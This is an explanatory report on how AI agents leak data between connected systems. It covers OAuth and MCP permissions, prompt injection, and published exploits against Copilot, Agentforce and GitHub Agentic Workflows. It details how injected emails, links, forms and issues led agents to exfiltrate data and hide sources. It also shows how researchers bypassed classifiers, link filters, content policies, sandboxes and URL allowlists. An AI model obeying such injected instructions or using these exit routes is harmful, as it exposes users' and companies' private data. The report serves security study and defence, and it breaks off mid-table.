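# AI agents and data leaks between systems: excessive permissions, lasting access and the measures against them

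## How an AI agent carries data between systems

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, reading their results and choosing the next step. A tool performs a single action, such as searching a mailbox or posting a comment. Companies and private users connect agents to the systems that hold their records, such as email, file storage, customer databases, team chat and source code repositories. Each system has its own rules for who may read or change its data. An agent that reads from one system (a source) and writes to another system or to a person (a destination) opens a route between them that the systems' own rules don't cover. In security, exfiltration means moving data to a party not entitled to it.

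Much of the public evidence on data leaks through AI agents dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from company incidents, vulnerability reports and experiments. The cases differ widely, but an ordinary office task can illustrate the mechanism behind most of them.

### One ordinary task

Suppose a manager at an online shop asks an agent to find the customer behind a delayed order and tell the courier firm the correct delivery address. The shop and the courier share a Slack channel. The agent has one tool that reads the customer database and another that posts to Slack.

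The model receives the manager's request together with a description of each tool, and outputs a structured call to look up the customer. The software that runs the model, known as the host, sends that call to the database with a credential attached. The database confirms that the credential is valid and permits reading customer records, then returns the whole record, which contains the address but also a phone number, a purchase history and a note about a disputed payment. The host adds the record to the model's context window, the text from which the model produces its next output. The window also holds the manager's request and whatever else the agent has fetched. The model then writes a message and calls the Slack tool. Slack confirms that the credential is valid and permits posting in that channel, and the courier's staff can read the message.

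Both checks worked. The database checked that the reader was authorised, and Slack checked that the sender was. But the database had no information about where the record would go next, and Slack received plain text with no mark of its origin. Both checks would also have passed if the model had pasted in the disputed payment, because neither tests whether the data may go to its destination.

A clerk with both windows open could make the same mistake. The shop would rely on the clerk's judgement to prevent it, just as it relies on the model's judgement when it uses an agent. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, give two reasons why the model's judgement may not be enough. Tools often return far more data than the task needs, and language models frequently misjudge what to hold back in complex tasks, even when they can recognise a single item as sensitive.

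### Connectors, MCP and tokens

Most people install a connector rather than set up each tool separately. A connector is a packaged set of tools that links an agent to an outside service such as Slack or Dropbox. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. In MCP, each outside service is reached through a server, and the host opens a separate client for each server.

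The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* document includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This isolation protects data. In the example, the Slack server receives nothing from the customer record unless the host sends it. But isolation also prevents any server from evaluating a transfer between services, because each server has access only to its own side. Only the host has access to both sides, so the document makes it responsible for enforcing security policy. The protocol does not specify how the host should do this, and its overview leaves each application to decide how it uses its model and manages the context.

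The credentials in the example are usually OAuth tokens, which let an application act on a user's account without the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) illustrates this with a printing service that needs a user's stored photos. The user approves the request after logging in to a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service an access token. The token has a scope, which lists the actions and data it permits, and it normally expires. Many applications also receive a refresh token, which lasts longer and lets them get new access tokens without asking the user again.

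The Model Context Protocol (MCP) builds on this scheme. Its *Authorization* (2026) specification requires a server to reject any token that the authorization server did not issue for that particular server. Clients should follow least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. But if a server does not name the scopes it needs, the client should request every scope the server lists, where such a list exists. And when a task needs a further permission, the client should request the new scope along with all those it requested before, so that it does not lose access it may still need. A connection that starts with few permissions can therefore only gain more as the agent attempts more kinds of work. The specification also makes authorization as a whole optional.

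Each of these rules applies to one token at one service. A scope can allow an agent to read files, but OAuth does not restrict where their contents may go afterwards.

### Borrowed permissions and separate accounts

OAuth allows an AI agent to act on behalf of a user or on its own behalf. An agent acting for a user can reach whatever that user can reach, within the scope of its access token. An agent with its own account has permissions that an administrator assigned to it directly.

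When an agent borrows its user's access, it is hard to establish afterwards who did what. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that agents' actions often can't be distinguished from their users'. It recommends delegation in which the agent proves what the user has allowed it to do and stays identifiable as a separate party. Giving the agent its own account solves the logging problem but can expose data to people who aren't allowed to see it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) describes agents that act for many users at once. If such an agent is in a team channel and its account can read payroll files, a colleague without access to payroll can ask it for the data. South found no popular protocol that supports an agent shared by people with different permissions. Neither arrangement would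 have stopped the message to the courier.

### Prompt injection

The example so far involves no attacker. But suppose the customer record has a notes field that customers can fill in through a web form. If a customer types text phrased as a command, that text enters the model's context window when the agent reads the record. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need an account on the database or on Slack, only a way to write text that the agent will later read.

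The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), it works because the manager's request, the tool descriptions and the fetched record all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Telling the model in its prompt to ignore injected instructions makes it less likely to follow them but does not remove the risk.

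Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately so that the text can never run. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison misleads engineers into expecting a similar fix. A database engine treats commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so it has no built-in distinction that a fix could enforce.

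Later work supports this. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible where a model maps instructions and data into the same vector space and nothing enforces a separation between them. The proof leaves open a defence that enforces the separation by other means. Marking the data does not enforce it, however. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice that creates no hard boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that attackers can trick even models trained to respect such separators.

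It is also hard to decide what the boundary should be. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that agents are useful partly because they take direction from what they read. Tool documentation, for example, comes from outside, but it has to change the agent's behaviour for the agent to use the tool. An agent summarising one software issue may find that the issue depends on another and rightly read that one too. On their account, an attack differs from these cases in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Today's agents cannot reliably tell where an instruction came from.

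### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

The injected note in the customer record is a new form of an old problem. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which let the compiler overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write in that directory.

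Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it by someone who lacks that authority. The compiler had its own standing permission as well as the authority of the user who ran it, and it could not specify which it was using for a given write. Checking for forbidden file names would not have helped much, because the list of sensitive files kept changing and some requests to write in that directory could be legitimate. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and would not have had one for the billing file.

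An agent that acts on a customer's note is like the compiler, and the customer is like the user who names the file. But the compiler ran fixed code, so a designer could check the code and tie each write to the proper authority. An agent chooses its actions using a model that processes everyone's text together. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what it can do when confused.

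Willison's lethal trifecta, set out in June 2025, describes when this kind of confusion can leak data. One agent must have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The courier agent has all three with only two tools, because the customer records are private, strangers can write in the notes field, and the Slack channel includes outsiders. A tool that loads an image from the web or shows the user a link to click also counts as external communication, because the requested address can contain private data.

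Willison listed more than a dozen products with this weakness, among them Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the flaw known as EchoLeak had just become public. Vendors had fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But no vendor can do that for connectors that users combine themselves, and Willison concluded that these users have to avoid the trifecta altogether. Meta's later Rule of Two turned similar reasoning into a design limit. The trifecta is a test for theft by an outsider, though, and even without untrusted content, a model can leak data accidentally by pasting too much of a record into a message.

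### Counting the routes

An agent can in principle move data from every source it reads to every destination it writes to, so the number of possible routes is the number of sources multiplied by the number of destinations. Suppose an agent can read six sources (a customer database, a mailbox, a calendar, a shared drive, a code repository and a personnel system) and write to five destinations (email, Slack, a support desk, a public issue tracker and a web form). It has 6 × 5 = 30 possible routes. The administrator approved eleven connections, but none of those approvals covered a route from a source to a destination. Adding one more service that the agent can both read and write adds two approvals and twelve routes, for a total of 7 × 6 = 42 routes.

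Lin and colleagues built a test agent for office work from four common tools: WhatsApp, an email tool, a notes application and a browser. It had 17 functions that retrieve user data and 6 that send data to a third party, which makes 102 possible pairs of a retrieving function and a sending function.

The product is only a rough guide. It includes impossible pairs, since one tool's output may be of no use as input to the other, and it misses routes that run through intermediate tools. For the four agents that Lin and colleagues tested, multiplication gives 530 pairs. They tested 474 chains of calls, after dropping implausible links and including longer chains, so the two totals are close but count different things. The product also leaves out what happens after delivery, when a second agent reads the message and passes its contents on.

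The count also gives every route the same weight. A route that puts personnel files on a public issue tracker counts the same as one that puts a calendar entry in a support ticket. An email tool counts as one destination although it can reach any address, and an image link that sends data out may not be on the list of destinations. The count measures how much nobody has reviewed, but how likely or severe a leak would be depends on factors the count leaves out.

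### Four kinds of failure

The failure in the courier example is leakage, meaning that data reaches someone not entitled to it. This can happen even when every permission is in order. Christodorescu and colleagues matched eleven real attacks on agents to the security principles they violated. All eleven violated secure information flow, the principle that data should move only where policy allows, and about half also violated least privilege. The researchers chose the cases as illustrations, so the proportions are weak evidence about incidents in general, but the cases do show that narrower permissions would not address every attack. Information-flow control addresses leakage directly by labelling data with its origin and permitted readers, then checking the labels before the agent uses or sends the data.

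An agent can hold excess permission for months without leaking data, but the excess increases the harm that a mistake or a thief could do. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a stolen token with broad scopes opens unrelated tools and data, and that revoking it interrupts every workflow that relies on it, which gives people a reason to delay. Sometimes an administrator grants too much permission at the outset, and sometimes the agent's abilities grow or change after approval, which is called permission drift.

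Access can have the right scope when it is approved and still last longer than its purpose requires. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that agents may keep working long after the user's first interaction, which makes refresh tokens more important. The token that lets an overnight job finish also works the following month, for the agent or anyone who has copied it, unless it expires or someone revokes it.

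Finally, one fault can affect several systems, because a single agent or its vendor holds keys to many of them. The same MCP guidance describes a case in which several services accept one token without checking which service it was issued for, so an attacker who compromises one service can enter the rest. MCP prevents this by requiring each server to accept only tokens issued for it. But this rule does not protect a host that holds ten separate, valid tokens, where one theft or one wrong decision by the model can affect all ten services.

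## Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce Agentforce: leaks that recurred after patches

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the email, files, calendars and Teams chats that they can open. By design, it has two parts of the lethal trifecta, because it reads both private records and email from anyone outside the company. In June 2025 researchers at the security firm Aim Security showed that it also had the third part, a way to send data out, and named the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed it, but in December 2026 the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more leaks that, like EchoLeak, began with an unopened email. Salesforce's Agentforce, which companies use to run agents on their customer records, also leaked in 2025 and again in 2026, both times through a public web form.

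### EchoLeak and the defences it passed

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it retrieves passages that look relevant and adds them to the model's context window. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that these passages could come from an outside email the employee had never opened. An email about a narrow subject would seldom match a question, so the researchers wrote a long one that covered many common office subjects. Copilot then retrieved it for questions on a range of topics.

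At that point the context window held the outsider's email alongside the company's documents. The email contained instructions for the model to find the most sensitive item there and put it in a web address in its answer. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Microsoft had several defences, and the researchers found a gap in each.

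A classifier was supposed to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. The researchers worded the email as a message to its human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Ordinary business email is full of instructions to the recipient, so there was little to distinguish the attack from legitimate messages. Ravia adds that such a classifier is hard to train because good collections of real injection attempts are scarce and attackers can vary subject, tone and language almost without limit.

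Copilot also filtered links to outside sites out of its answers. It writes those answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text that has more than one way to write a link. The filter recognised the usual form but missed a less common one that also works. This gap alone would have leaked data if the employee clicked the link. The same gap existed for images, which a browser requests without a click as soon as it displays the page. The request includes the image's full address, so whoever runs the server can read any data contained in that address from the server's logs.

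The browser had its own check, a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a web page may load material. Copilot's policy excluded the attacker's server but allowed a long list of Microsoft domains. The researchers searched the list for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Then they found one in Teams that had no such condition. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams forwarded the request to the attacker's server with the data still in the address. The policy could not block this second request because it applied only to requests made by the browser.

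Copilot normally cites the sources behind an answer, which might have drawn the employee's attention to a strange email. But the email contained an instruction not to cite it, which the model followed. According to *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image.

Reddy and Gujral matched each stage of the attack to standard security controls. They count the retrieval step as a breach of least privilege because it put untrusted outside text into the same context as internal files. Copilot had a filter before retrieval and several after it, but no control during retrieval that compared where an instruction came from with how sensitive the data was. Information-flow control is meant to add that comparison.

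Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft made the first partial repairs in April and completed the fix in May, on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw was published on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Ravia makes the stronger claim that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

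Aim presented the attack as the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application, meaning that the victim only has to use Copilot normally. But Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called it an extended variant of an attack already seen in other products, so Microsoft had some warning about the design, though not necessarily about the Teams service.

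### SearchLeak and CoSnitch: instructions inside a link

A year later Varonis, another security company, reported a Copilot leak that involved no hostile document. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a link to Microsoft's own site that opened Copilot Enterprise Search with a query already filled in. Search engines commonly accept such links, but Copilot treated the query as a full prompt and carried out any instructions in it. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot processed those instructions as the employee's own request to search their mailbox and put the result in an image address.

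SearchLeak crossed a different boundary from EchoLeak. EchoLeak used an outside email, which a careful system could label as external. In SearchLeak, the attacker's text arrived in the place reserved for the user's own request, which a system normally trusts most. A defence that only marked retrieved documents as untrusted would have missed it. The link also pointed to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters based on a link's domain would not have blocked it.

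To guard against dangerous formatting in Copilot's answers, Microsoft wrapped each finished answer so that the browser would show any markup as plain text. But Copilot displays an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, so the browser had already requested the image before the answer was wrapped. The content security policy still blocked unknown servers, but it allowed Bing, whose image search will fetch a picture from an address it receives. Bing fetched the attacker's address and delivered the data with the request.

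In the demonstration, the leaked data was an email subject line containing a security code. According to Taler, an attacker could also have reached message contents, calendar entries, meeting notes, and any SharePoint or OneDrive file that Copilot had indexed and the victim could open. One-time codes are especially dangerous to leak because an attacker who gets one within a few minutes may be able to take over an account on an unrelated service.

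Microsoft had also seen prompts supplied through a link before. Taler had used the technique against the consumer version of Copilot in an attack called Reprompt. Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The attack was hard to investigate because, as Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt* explains, the attacker's server supplied the commands after the first prompt, so nobody could tell from the link what data the attack would take. Taler's team was surprised that the same way in still worked on the enterprise product, which was supposed to have stronger guardrails.

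Varonis published CoSnitch, another attack on consumer Copilot, in August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes malicious links combined with "memory poisoning", the planting of false entries in what the assistant remembers between conversations. The researchers worked out how to bypass Copilot's guardrails partly by questioning it about itself. In its advisory of 18 August, Microsoft listed the affected product as Copilot Web and said it had already fixed the flaw, again with no action needed from users. Microsoft did not describe the channel through which data left Copilot, so CoSnitch is poor evidence about whether an earlier channel had reopened. It does show that links were still a way into consumer Copilot seven months after the Reprompt patch.

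### Conflicting ratings for SearchLeak

Published severity ratings for SearchLeak range from medium to the top of the scale. Some of the disagreement is about the facts, but much of it comes from mixing two scales. Microsoft's advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rated the flaw "Critical" in the company's own categories and 6.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard on which 6.5 counts as medium. Varonis repeated "critical" but left out the number. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* then added a score Microsoft never gave, reporting the company's rating as "10/10 critical".

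Sources also disagree about the flaw's severity score. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, which is high, because its analysts assumed that no user interaction was necessary. The Next Web disputed this and said that Microsoft's record and the database's both showed 6.5. The change history in CVEfeed's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) contains both scores. Microsoft's 6.5 appeared on 4 June, and an analyst added the 7.5 on 8 June with the user interaction field changed.

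Microsoft's value for that field fits the attack better, since the victim had to click a link. The database's analyst made the assessment a week before Varonis published the details on 15 June, and had little more than a one-sentence description to work from. CoSnitch, which also needed some action by the user, scored 8.8, compared with 6.5 for SearchLeak. Microsoft rated the two flaws the same for leakage, and the scores differ only because it judged that CoSnitch could also alter data and disrupt the service.

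A company's potential loss depends on what each employee can open and what Copilot has indexed, and none of these numbers measures that. CVSS rates the loss of confidentiality only as high, low or none, so a mailbox of newsletters gets the same "high" as one that holds acquisition plans.

### ReLeak: the same email, three new exits

The team behind EchoLeak returned to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three zero-click attack chains that use an email to steal data. Each starts the same way as EchoLeak, with an outsider sending an email that the employee leaves unread and Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary work question. Microsoft had changed its injection defences since 2025, but they stopped none of the three chains, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

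One chain again used an image that the browser loaded automatically, and Bing passed the request to an outside server. SearchLeak had used a similar channel only months earlier, but it had needed a click. Bing was also on the list of permitted domains that Ravia printed in full in 2025, so anyone who read that article could see that Copilot's pages would load images from Bing. It had also just become clear from Teams that a permitted domain with a fetching service could pass requests to outside servers.

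The next chain used files. Copilot can now create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents, and the researchers got it to save one with a link containing confidential data. Microsoft's servers process new files in OneDrive and SharePoint in the background, and they contacted the address in the link while doing so. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Russian for "You don't even need to open the email"), reports that the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the document. An employee watching the chat would therefore not have seen the leak.

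The remaining chain used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short programs in an isolated sandbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic can enter or leave the sandbox. The researchers broke that isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, and its CVSS score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, though Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed the flaw in those agents.

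The file and sandbox chains also show a limit of the 2025 defences. Link redaction and the content security policy both protect the page where the employee reads the answer, but a program running in a sandbox and a server processing a saved file bypass that page. When Microsoft let Copilot write files and run code, it added ways for data to leave that the older checks did not cover.

Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the file processing on 11 November and the Bing channel on 15 November.

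### Agentforce: from images to DNS lookups

Something similar happened with Salesforce. Many companies put a Web-to-Lead form on their website, where potential customers can leave contact details and a message. Salesforce saves each submission as a record in the company's customer database. When an Agentforce agent later works on the record, it reads the stranger's message, much as the agent in the courier example reads the customer's note.

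In September 2025 the security firm Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack that entered through this form. The injected text made the agent collect customer data and put it in an image address. Salesforce's content security policy allowed images only from approved domains, but one of these had expired. The researchers bought that domain, which the policy still allowed. Salesforce recovered it and, from 8 September 2025, blocked its agents from producing links to sites outside a list of Trusted URLs.

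A year later, researchers at Zenity Labs got data out again with an attack called SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the attack started from the same kind of form and evaded the Trusted URLs control through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as website addresses into the numbers that computers use to connect. A computer looks up the name before it connects, and the query usually ends up at a name server controlled by the domain's owner. If the name contains data, the owner receives the data with the query, without any web page or image having to load.

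Zenity's demonstration extracted company names and deal sizes, but the agent's query tool could have returned any other data it could read, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts. The attacker needed neither a Salesforce login nor a click from an employee, because the agent triggered the leak during its routine work on the record. Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, and Salesforce closed the gap in its URL redaction on 18 August.

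The six cases compare as follows.

| Case and disclosure | Way in | Action by the user | Data within reach | Way out | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Outside email | Ordinary question to Copilot | Anything in Copilot's context | Image request relayed by Teams | May 2025 |
| ForcedLeak, September 2025 | Public web form | Ordinary use of the agent | Customer records | Image request to a lapsed trusted domain | September 2025 |
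| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Query inside a Microsoft link | One click | Email, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive | Image request relayed by Bing | By 4 June 2026 |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Malicious link and planted memory, consumer Copilot | Some interaction | Sensitive data held by Copilot | Absent from Microsoft's advisory | By 18 August 2026 |
| SalesBleed, September 2026 | Public web form | None beyond the agent's routine work | Customer records open to the agent's query tool | DNS lookup | 18 August 2026 |
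| ReLeak, December 2026 | Outside email | Ordinary question to Copilot | Whatever the user can open | Image request relayed by Bing; background file processing; code interpreter | September to November 2026 |

### Does closing a channel close the route?

Judging from this table, patching an outbound channel may achieve little, because attackers can still reach private data the same way and only need another channel to send it out. ReLeak and SalesBleed both entered as the attacks before the patches had, then sent data out through a different channel. The email that Copilot retrieved in 2026 came in the same way as the one from 2025, and Salesforce's web form still delivered strangers' text to an agent that could query customer records.

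SearchLeak and CoSnitch fit this pattern less well because they came in through links, which EchoLeak's patch did not address. Reprompt and SearchLeak shared an entry point that Microsoft had closed in the consumer product but left open in the enterprise one. The Next Web counts Reprompt, SearchLeak and EchoLeak as three disclosures in six months, each of which got past the protections from the previous fix. That overstates the pattern, since EchoLeak was disclosed a year before SearchLeak, and Reprompt concerned a different product.

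Microsoft's fix for SearchLeak stopped the published attack but left a very similar exit through Bing, which ReLeak then used. Microsoft may have fixed another part of the chain, perhaps the link or the timing of the safeguard, and left Bing unchanged. Or it may have closed one Bing service while another could do the same job. Microsoft didn't disclose in its SearchLeak advisory which part it changed.

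Three things weaken the inference. Researchers publish the attacks that work, so nobody outside these companies knows how many attempts the patches defeated. The products also changed between attacks. Two of ReLeak's routes for getting data out came from Copilot's work with files and code, and a flaw in a new feature is a different failing from an old flaw left unfixed. Finally, the companies that found these flaws sell protection for AI systems, and Ravia's article ends by recommending Aim's own product. This commercial interest is no reason to doubt the flaws, which both vendors fixed, but it is a reason to be cautious about verdicts like Cato's that "too little progress has been made".

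The narrow form of the claim still holds. In both products, the vendor blocked one way of sending data out, and researchers later extracted data from the same kind of source, through the same kind of entry point, by another route. Two products are a small sample, but the mechanism explains the result well enough that I would be surprised if the pattern were limited to them.

Closing every exit would prevent leaks to outsiders, even when an email deceives the agent. For Copilot, that would mean no outside images or links in answers, no network access from the sandbox, and no server that contacts addresses found in a generated file. Each restriction removes something that customers use, and someone has to extend the list with every new feature. Vendors can also keep hostile text away from private data. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches after EchoLeak included options to restrict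 Copilot's use of outside communications in some contexts. They acknowledge that Copilot may then ignore an email that the employee needed it to read.

### The case for layers and server-side fixes

Microsoft and Salesforce both rely on several partial defences. There is a reasonable case for this, because no known filter catches every injected instruction, and an attacker who gets past one defence still has to get past the others. According to Taler, SearchLeak would have failed if any one of the three weaknesses it exploited had been absent. Reddy and Gujral also recommend combining defences, based on EchoLeak. They propose stricter separation of outside text, better filters on input and output, access rules based on where data came from, and a tighter content security policy.

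The layers of defence also slowed the researchers down. Ravia's team began with a link that needed a click, moved to images, ran into the content security policy, found a SharePoint service that needed the user's consent, and finally reached Teams. A less patient attacker might have stopped at any of these points, but AI agents are making persistence easier. For ReLeak, Cato's researchers directed agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt.

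Multiplying the failure rates of several filters can overstate how well they work together. If four filters each stop nine attacks in ten and fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets through. But in EchoLeak, the link filter missed a certain notation every time, and the Teams service forwarded every request of a certain kind. An attacker who has found such gaps can combine them repeatedly until the vendor fixes one. The calculation also assumes that every attack meets all four filters, whereas ReLeak's file and sandbox chains bypassed some of them.

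Reddy and Gujral argue that a hard separation between outside and internal text could have blocked EchoLeak. Putting tags around outside text, one way they propose to achieve this, looks weaker than they suggest because tags do not create a hard boundary. They also propose access rules based on the origin of data, which do not depend on the model following instructions, provided that ordinary software enforces them.

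Because Microsoft and Salesforce run these services themselves, a server-side fix reaches every customer at once, including those who would have put off an update for months. Microsoft said in its advisories for SearchLeak and CoSnitch that it had fully mitigated both flaws before publication and that customers did not need to do anything. Attackers who read the researchers' articles could therefore no longer use the same attack chain.

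These fixes were delivered quickly once they were ready, but preparing them took weeks or months. EchoLeak took about four months from report to full repair, and Reprompt about five. For ReLeak, the code interpreter flaw took between four and seven weeks, and the other two flaws roughly twelve to sixteen. Salesforce took roughly seven to eleven weeks to fix SalesBleed. Customers could do little in the meantime, since they had not been told. In EchoLeak's case, Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Customers can still limit the damage in advance by reducing what Copilot can read, as The Next Web recommends.

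### Demonstrated leaks and known thefts

All six cases are demonstrations by researchers, and none of the accounts identifies a victim. Microsoft's advisories for SearchLeak and CoSnitch mark both flaws as not exploited. Cato said on publication that it knew of no affected customers or real attacks using ReLeak. Poireault's account of SalesBleed describes what Zenity did and reports no theft.

Some of the writing on EchoLeak blurs this distinction. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. Data did leave the system, but it was researchers who took it, while testing the system. Reddy and Gujral also report that Microsoft found no sign of exploitation by anyone else.

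Microsoft's statements are good evidence against large-scale theft and weaker evidence against a few careful attacks on chosen targets. Their strength depends on whether a theft would have left traces and who could have seen them. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the employee's browser contacted only Microsoft's own services, so a company watching its network would have seen ordinary traffic. In ReLeak's file chain, the request came from Microsoft's servers after the chat had ended. Microsoft was much better placed to detect a theft, since Teams, Bing and its file-processing servers made the outside requests, but it has not published how far back its records went or what it searched for.

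## GitHub: a public issue that exposed a private repository

GitHub stores source code in repositories, which an organisation can make public or private. Only people the organisation has given access can read a private repository. On most public repositories, anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, a post that reports a bug or asks a question. In July 2026 Noma Security, the firm that found ForcedLeak, showed that an AI agent could copy a file from a private repository into a public issue. Noma named the attack GitLost. Unlike the Copilot and Agentforce attacks, which had to send data to an outside server, GitLost moved data only within GitHub.

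### Three settings that combined into a leak

The agent ran in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub began previewing in February 2026. A team describes a job in plain language, and a language model carries it out inside GitHub Actions, the system that runs tasks when something happens in a repository. According to Levi's *GitLost*, the workflow that Noma tested started when someone assigned an issue to a person. It could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and post a comment in reply.

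Each setting has an ordinary use. It makes sense for the agent to start work when an issue is assigned, the answer to a question may be in another repository, and the person who asked expects a reply. But together the settings passed an outsider's text to the model, let it read private files, and let it publish them in a comment. Noma's issue looked like a routine message from a sales executive, but its questions included a request for a private file. The agent fetched the README, the file that introduces a repository, from one public and one private repository, and posted both in its reply.

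Levi writes that the attacker needed no credentials. The attacker needed none from the organisation, but did need a GitHub account to open an issue, which anyone can register. The issue also had to be assigned. Levi says an automation did this, whereas mcp.directory's *GitLost* reports that the researchers assigned the issue themselves. Levi adds that other triggers also worked.

Noma used its own repositories, and the private file held only a line of test text. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reported two months later that nobody had confirmed a real attack.

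### Why network isolation did not help

GitHub had designed the product assuming that attackers would sometimes deceive the agent. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published four months before the disclosure, describes an agent that runs in an isolated container and has no direct access to credentials. A firewall blocks traffic from the container except to listed domains. The agent can't change anything on GitHub directly. It proposes actions, called safe outputs, which separate software checks and carries out after the agent has finished. The checks cover the kind and number of actions and remove secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses.

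The leak broke none of these rules. The agent read the private file through GitHub's own MCP server, whose token permitted it. It contacted no outside server, so the firewall had nothing to block. The workflow allowed one comment, and the agent proposed one. The README contained no password or link to remove. GitHub displayed the comment to anyone who opened the page. Blocking comments would have stopped the leak, but also the replies that the workflow existed to write.

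In the configuration that mcp.directory reproduces, one rule set which repositories the agent could read, and another set which actions it could propose but accepted any content in them. No rule checked whether text from a private repository was about to appear in a public comment. The token was read-only, which protected the private repository from changes but not from copying.

The remaining safeguard was the model's own judgement. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the model refused the request when it stood alone, but complied once the researchers added an ordinary linking word that made it look like part of the existing task. A reader quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) observed that this changed how the guardrail classified the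 request, but not the request's content.

The accounts disagree about which guardrail failed. Expert Insights blames Copilot's built-in refusals, although the workflow file that Noma published specifies Claude Opus 4.6. mcp.directory blames the separate scan that checks proposed actions for threats. Levi says the model reframed its output when it should have refused, which fits a failure of the model better than a failure of the scan. If the scan was running, it also missed the leak.

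### The GitHub MCP attack of 2025

The Swiss company Invariant Labs had demonstrated a very similar leak in May 2025. Its *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a developer who connects Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to GitHub through GitHub's MCP server. The server works through the user's account (heise online, *Attack via GitHub MCP server*), so the agent can read the developer's private repositories as well as public ones.

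The attacker opened an issue on one of the developer's public repositories. When the developer asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the attacker's text, gathered material from private repositories and put it in a publicly readable pull request (a proposed code change). The demonstration exposed the names of private projects, the developer's salary and a plan to move to South America. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison identified the attack as a case of the lethal trifecta in which a single MCP server supplied all three parts.

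Agentic Workflows changed much of this arrangement.

| | GitHub MCP server, 2025 | Agentic Workflows, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
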